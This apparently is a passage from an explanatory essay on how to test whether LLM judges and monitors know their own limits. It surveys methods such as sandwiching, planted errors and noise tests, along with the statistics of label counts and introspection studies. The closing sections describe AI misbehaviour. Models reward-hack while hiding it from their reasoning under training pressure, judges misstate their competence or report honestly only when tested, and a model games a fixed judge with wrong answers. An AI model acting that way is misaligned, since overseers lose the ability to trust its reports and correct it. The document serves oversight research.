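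In a toy task where a small model chose between candidates, the 90% ranges contained the true reward 93% of the time. They were wide, with an average width of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the methods in that comparison updated their ranges the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether updating was necessary.

Lee and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics questions and 1,024 unlabelled questions from other subjects. It averaged 56.6% on three benchmarks outside mathematics, compared with 52.9% for the best competing method and 57.8% for training with all the labels. This suggests the ranges are useful for training, but the toy task was the only one where the researchers checked how often the ranges contained the true reward.

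Training could also make false the assumption behind the ranges, that answers in the same judgment state are equally likely to be right before and after the change. The judge that assigns the states stays fixed, so a model could learn to write wrong answers that fall into the same states as good ones. The weights would then show no unusual cases, and the ranges would stay narrow around scores that were too high. The operator could detect the problem only with labels for the current model's answers, and would have to keep collecting them as training continued.

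## How can a competence report be checked when nobody has the answer?

The usual measures of a judge's self-knowledge, such as ECE and AUROC, require someone to know which verdicts were right, and on the hardest tasks nobody does. An operator can instead test the judge on cases where someone else knows the answer and the judge doesn't, and hope that it behaves the same way on the rest. Or the operator can look for signs of error that are detectable without knowing the answer, such as two verdicts that contradict each other.

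| Check | Who supplies the answer | What a failure reveals | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Experts, after the judge has finished | The judge misreports its limits on questions beyond it | Whether this holds for questions beyond the experts |
| Planted errors | Whoever planted them | The judge misses errors of that kind | Whether it notices other kinds |
| Delayed answers | Later events | The judge was wrong on real cases | Whether the current judge is the same |
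| Degraded inputs | Nobody, if the operator tracks only confidence | Confidence ignores the missing evidence | Whether confidence is right on intact inputs |
| Equivalent questions | Nobody | At least one reply is wrong | Whether any reply is right |
| Agreement between judges | Nobody | At least one judge is wrong | Whether any judge is right |

### Experts who hold back the answer

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*. It uses a model that is better than ordinary people at some task but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. Experts check the result only after that. The non-experts face the problem everyone would face with a model that outperformed all experts, except that here experts can catch their mistakes.

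In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version. People answered exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed, with and without help from an unreliable chat assistant.

| Task | Accuracy alone | Confidence alone | Accuracy with assistant | Confidence with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
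| Exam questions | 57% | 54% | 75% | 80% |
| Timed reading | 49% | 38% | 77% | 75% |

Average confidence stayed fairly close to accuracy, but the most confident answers were much less reliable than they seemed. Bowman and colleagues combined four participants' answers by multiplying their probabilities. When the combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, the answers were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. That is about 16 errors in 84 exam answers, whereas 99% accuracy would give about one. Multiplying probabilities makes sense only if people err independently, but all four had consulted the same assistant.

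The experiment also left out the hardest part of Cotra's proposal. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide without feedback whether their method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their results.

An AI overseer can be tested this way by putting it in the non-experts' place as the judge and having it state its confidence on cases that only the experts can settle. Elasky and colleagues ran debate experiments with much the same structure but did not record the judges' confidence. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) lists other uses of sandwiching, including *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which larger models are trained on imperfect labels from small ones. In all of these uses, answers can be checked only up to the experts' level. A judge that reports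 its limits well on questions between its own level and the experts' might not do so on questions that nobody can answer.

The choice of experts also matters. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which experts' and crowd workers' ratings had a correlation close to zero. The crowd workers agreed with one another moderately well, so their ratings alone would not have revealed that they disagreed with the experts. A judge that matched one group would have looked incompetent when checked against the other. Even in medicine, studies often use few or no experts to validate the judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies had used none, and the median number was three.

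### Planted errors

An operator without experts can create cases with known answers by inserting a flaw at a chosen place in sound work, as Wang and colleagues did with the records of research agents. If the judge misses the flaw, the operator can check whether it reported low confidence.

A judge that rejects every answer catches every flaw, so counting the flaws it catches is not enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) pairs each faulty answer with a matched correct one. The faulty answers rely on a clause that a newer version of the document has replaced. A judge gets credit only if it names that clause and gives the right reason, and its false alarms on the correct answers count against it, so a judge that rejects everything would score zero.

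The opposite problem arises when a test contains very few errors. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models can find faulty pairs in BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences for testing grammatical knowledge. The models agreed with a majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, about as often as a panel of five people did. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so approving every pair would have given 94.5% agreement. The models found 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%.

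*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports this weakness in its own testing. Its system for detecting fabricated citations, which included a model judge, agreed with hand-checked labels 96% of the time, but a judge that called every citation real might have done as well. The researchers therefore labelled a second sample of 150 citations that contained more fabrications. When the judge overruled a stricter automatic checker and called a citation real, it was right in 43 of 45 cases. When the system called a citation fabricated, it was right in only 48 of 60. The first test had hidden this difference. A weakness of the second test is that only one person labelled the citations.

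Planted errors can also be too easy to spot. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) points out that a correct label can still be useless for validation if something superficial gives it away. The paper proposes measuring how well simple predictors do when they cannot see the quality in question, including one that sees only the length of the text. On pairs from MT-Bench, superficial cues were enough to reach 67.4%. A judge that scores 70% there has therefore demonstrated very little, and its confidence may reflect the same cues. An operator who plants errors with one model and writes the clean versions with another risks creating such a cue.

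### Waiting for the answer

Some answers become known later. A judge can state how likely a software change is to cause a failure, and the operator can score that forecast after the change has been in use for a month. The operator can also score a forecast of whether a proof is correct, once somebody has converted the proof into a form that a computer can check. These cases are real, not constructed, and the judge cannot have seen the outcomes in training.

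But the operator usually learns the outcomes only of changes that went ahead, so it can't tell which rejections were wrong, and a judge that is far too cautious can look excellent. Testing a random sample of the rejected changes in a safe setting would help. The results are also a month old, and the judge's supplier may have replaced the model since then.

### Taking evidence away

An operator who does not know the answer may still know whether a judge's performance should rise or fall. Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, tested whether a model gets worse as they damage its input. They had GPT-5-mini predict labels from tables of measurements and from short texts such as film reviews. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the numbers, or made more and more typing errors and word deletions in the texts, and looked for a significant downward trend in accuracy.

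Adding noise lowered accuracy on all four text datasets, but on only 49 of the 138 tables where the model chose a category and 5 of the 21 where it predicted a number. The model's accuracy on the original tables also tended to be lower where noise made no difference. On those tables, it may have relied on shortcuts or memorized associations, or it may already have been close to guessing, which left little accuracy for noise to reduce. Either would be a reason not to use the model.

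This protocol needs labels because it tracks accuracy, but a version that tracked the judge's confidence would not need them. If a judge is 90% confident that a proof is valid, and is still 90% confident after the operator deletes the lemma the whole proof depends on, its confidence cannot have been based on checking that lemma.

A fall in confidence would be less informative, since a missing page is much easier to notice than a subtle mistake. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses damage that is harder to see. The researchers gave some reviewers a record of which clauses were still in force, after removing a quarter or half of its links or adding 10% false ones. They compared each reviewer with a simple program that looked clauses up in the same damaged record. If a reviewer's results worsen about as much as the program's, the reviewer is probably repeating the record without checking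 it against the text.

### Contradictions and agreement

A judge's replies to equivalent questions can expose an error even when nobody knows the answer. Suppose a judge gives a proof an 80% chance of being valid and, in a separate session, a 50% chance of containing an error. The two figures should add up to 100%, but they add up to 130%, so at least one must be off by 15 points or more. Bowman and colleagues' participants ran a similar check on their assistant by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and treating contradictions as a warning.

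Consistent replies prove much less, because a judge can repeat the same misconception however the operator words the question. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, 2026) is named for this problem.

Agreement between different judges has the same limitation. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared five judges of a model that coaches dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, agreement between rankings did not distinguish two locally run judges from the commercial ones. The comparison did expose answers that had been cut off, and one judge's reports of invented information that no other judge supported. But no dental expert had graded the answers, and DeShong and colleagues warn that judges with a shared bias can agree and still be wrong. They propose a final stage in which experts grade without seeing the judges' scores. This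 stage is important because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Disagreement is more informative, though it may not indicate incompetence. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between human experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed about how to apply a coding scheme. Many of those texts were probably unclear to everyone. Sending them to a stronger judge would not help much until somebody clarified the scheme.

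### Three hundred cases

Suppose a judge claims to be 99% sure of certain verdicts, and an operator with an answer key checks *n* of them and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. At 95% confidence, 30 verdicts without an error therefore support a claim that the error rate is below about 10%, and 300 support a claim of 1%. If the operator finds one error, supporting the 1% claim requires checking 473 verdicts in total, and with two errors it requires 628.

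Bowman and colleagues' 84 most confident exam answers could not have supported a 1% claim even if every one had been right.

The test cases must also resemble the work being overseen. Three hundred correct verdicts on school algebra are little evidence that an overseer can judge research proofs. A monitor must be tested on harmful actions, and an operator needs about 300 of them to show that it misses fewer than 1%. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the operator would have to sample around 300,000 actions at random to find that many. Planting harmful actions is therefore more practical, despite the drawbacks.

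The labels must also have a lower error rate than the one claimed for the judge. If the experts mislabel 1% of cases, a perfect judge has only a 5% chance of matching them on all 300 cases.

Research on judge statistics often recommends far fewer labels because it has a different goal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per experimental condition, kept separate from any data used to tune the judge. That may be enough to correct an average score, but not to certify that errors are rare. Even 30 labels can be hard to get when experts are scarce, as they are for old programming languages such as COBOL. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) developed a method for checking judges of such code. They warn that companies otherwise end up evaluating models with untested judges.

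### Correcting the average

An operator who knows how often a judge errs can correct its overall results without knowing which verdicts are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses a formula that epidemiologists apply to imperfect medical tests. If the judge accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *b* of wrong ones, and approves a share *s* of all answers, then

true share of right answers = (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

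If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and approves 60% of all answers, then an estimated 50% of the answers are right. If it approves only 30%, the estimate is zero, because that is the share it would approve if every answer were wrong.

The operator has to estimate *a* and *b* from labelled answers, which limits the precision of the result. In one of the paper's examples, with those error rates, a confidence interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 labels, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of answers. The paper also gives a method for choosing how many right and wrong answers to label, which reduces the number of labels needed.

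Reusing one model's error rates for another can even reverse their ranking. Suppose the same judge accepts 45% of a second model's wrong answers instead of 30%. Only 45% of the second model's answers are right, but the judge approves 65% of all its answers. With the first model's error rates, the formula estimates its accuracy at 59%, so the worse model appears clearly better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns of such reversals, which can come with high apparent confidence.

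The judge's own confidence can help produce a more accurate estimate from the same labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that is plausible given the labelled cases. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. The reduction reached about 30% when the cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence and each group was estimated separately. The confidence only has to sort cases into groups where the judge behaves differently, so it doesn't have to be calibrated.

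Corrections can still take a lot of human work. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* describes a correction for judges of feedback on faulty Python programs. The correction cut the largest error in the estimated scores to 1.2 percentage points, half that of the best panel of judges, but the human labels took about 200 hours.

An operator can use a corrected average to see how good a model is, but a reader can't use it to decide whether to believe a particular verdict. To help the reader decide, the operator would have to check the judge's verdicts separately at each level of confidence, with enough labels for each level.

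### Does a judge know something about itself that others don't?

A judge might report low confidence because it has detected a problem in its own reasoning, or because the case has features, such as dense notation, that would lower any model's confidence. Only the first kind of signal, which is private to the judge, could reveal a weakness specific to that judge. Moran and Whiting found almost no private signal in models that had not been trained to predict themselves, which leaves open whether training could produce one.

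Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, devised a *cross-prediction test* of whether a model has private access to itself. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own replies, such as the second character, and then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same record of Llama's behaviour. If Llama has no private access to itself, GPT-4o should predict these features at least as well as Llama does.

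On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o remained worse than Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour, even when given more examples of it. However, the models could not usefully predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer when challenged (74.5%, against 76.5% for GPT-4o).

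Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a self-report counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any judgement an outsider could reach with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models whether their *temperature*, the setting that controls how random their output is, was high or low. After writing a sentence they had been told to make crazy, the models nearly always answered "high", whatever the setting. The models judged their own temperature no more accurately than they judged that of other models.

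A model's competence is harder to predict than the second character of its reply, because competence depends on the truth as well as on the model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) applied the cross-prediction test to competence. After training, Llama 3 70B predicted with 77.6% accuracy whether it would answer an exam question correctly. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, reached 78.2%. When the predictors could also see Llama's answer, Qwen did better than Llama, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

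Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such tests hide whatever private knowledge models have of their own correctness. The small models they studied succeeded or failed together on 75% to 80% of questions, so an outsider could predict a model's success well just by recognizing hard questions. They therefore looked at questions one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activations predicted its success better than probes of another model's, by about 5%. On mathematics questions, they had no advantage. A model may have some private sense of whether it remembers a fact but none of whether its reasoning is sound, which would be more valuable for judging proofs or code.

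Models seem to know equally little about their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure or break a rule. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when they made predictions about capable AI agents in general, and 0.35 when the researchers used the other models' predictions about themselves. Frontier models were no better at identifying their own tendencies.

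*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. The results may be compatible, since explaining an answer a model has just given is a different task from forecasting whether an answer will be right.

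None of these experiments asked judges to predict their own wrong verdicts, but the test would be easy to adapt. If a second model predicts a judge's errors as well as the judge does, an operator could ask the second model instead without losing accuracy. Keeping a record of the judge's past verdicts may improve the predictions. Xiao and colleagues found that a small predictor trained on the results of eight models was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than separate predictors each trained on one model's results.

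### Reports that are not sincere

A judge might also know its limits and misstate them, rather than being honestly mistaken about them. It could claim competence because training rewarded judges that rarely declined, or claim incompetence to avoid flagging something. On labelled cases, the tests that detect ordinary overconfidence also detect false claims of competence, because the two look the same. These tests stop working if the judge can tell them from real use and reports honestly only when tested. Mixing test cases into the judge's normal work makes them harder to recognize, provided they look like the rest.

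Blandfort and Pawar found a mild distortion in this direction. Models' estimates were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they described their own harmful behaviour than when they described a generic AI agent's. This doesn't show that the models intended to deceive, since they may simply have learned to speak well of themselves. Comparing a judge's internal signals with its statements wouldn't settle whether it intended to deceive either, because a model's internal doubt can be missing from its answer for other reasons.

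Training can make the problem worse when it acts on a model's account of its own conduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

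The model also seems to have cheated more often, since signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. If the hacks themselves rose by as much, every 100 at the start became 126. The number the model didn't mention grew from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. An operator who counted the suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, presumably from whatever graded the model, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less often.

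The run concerned reward hacking, but the same thing could happen with reports of competence. If training penalizes a judge for saying "I cannot assess this", the phrase will become rarer whether or not the judge can assess more cases. OpenAI's confessions method avoids part of this danger by rewarding the report separately from the work. But a grader still has to tell truthful reports from false ones, and when nobody has the answer, it has no answer key to check them against.
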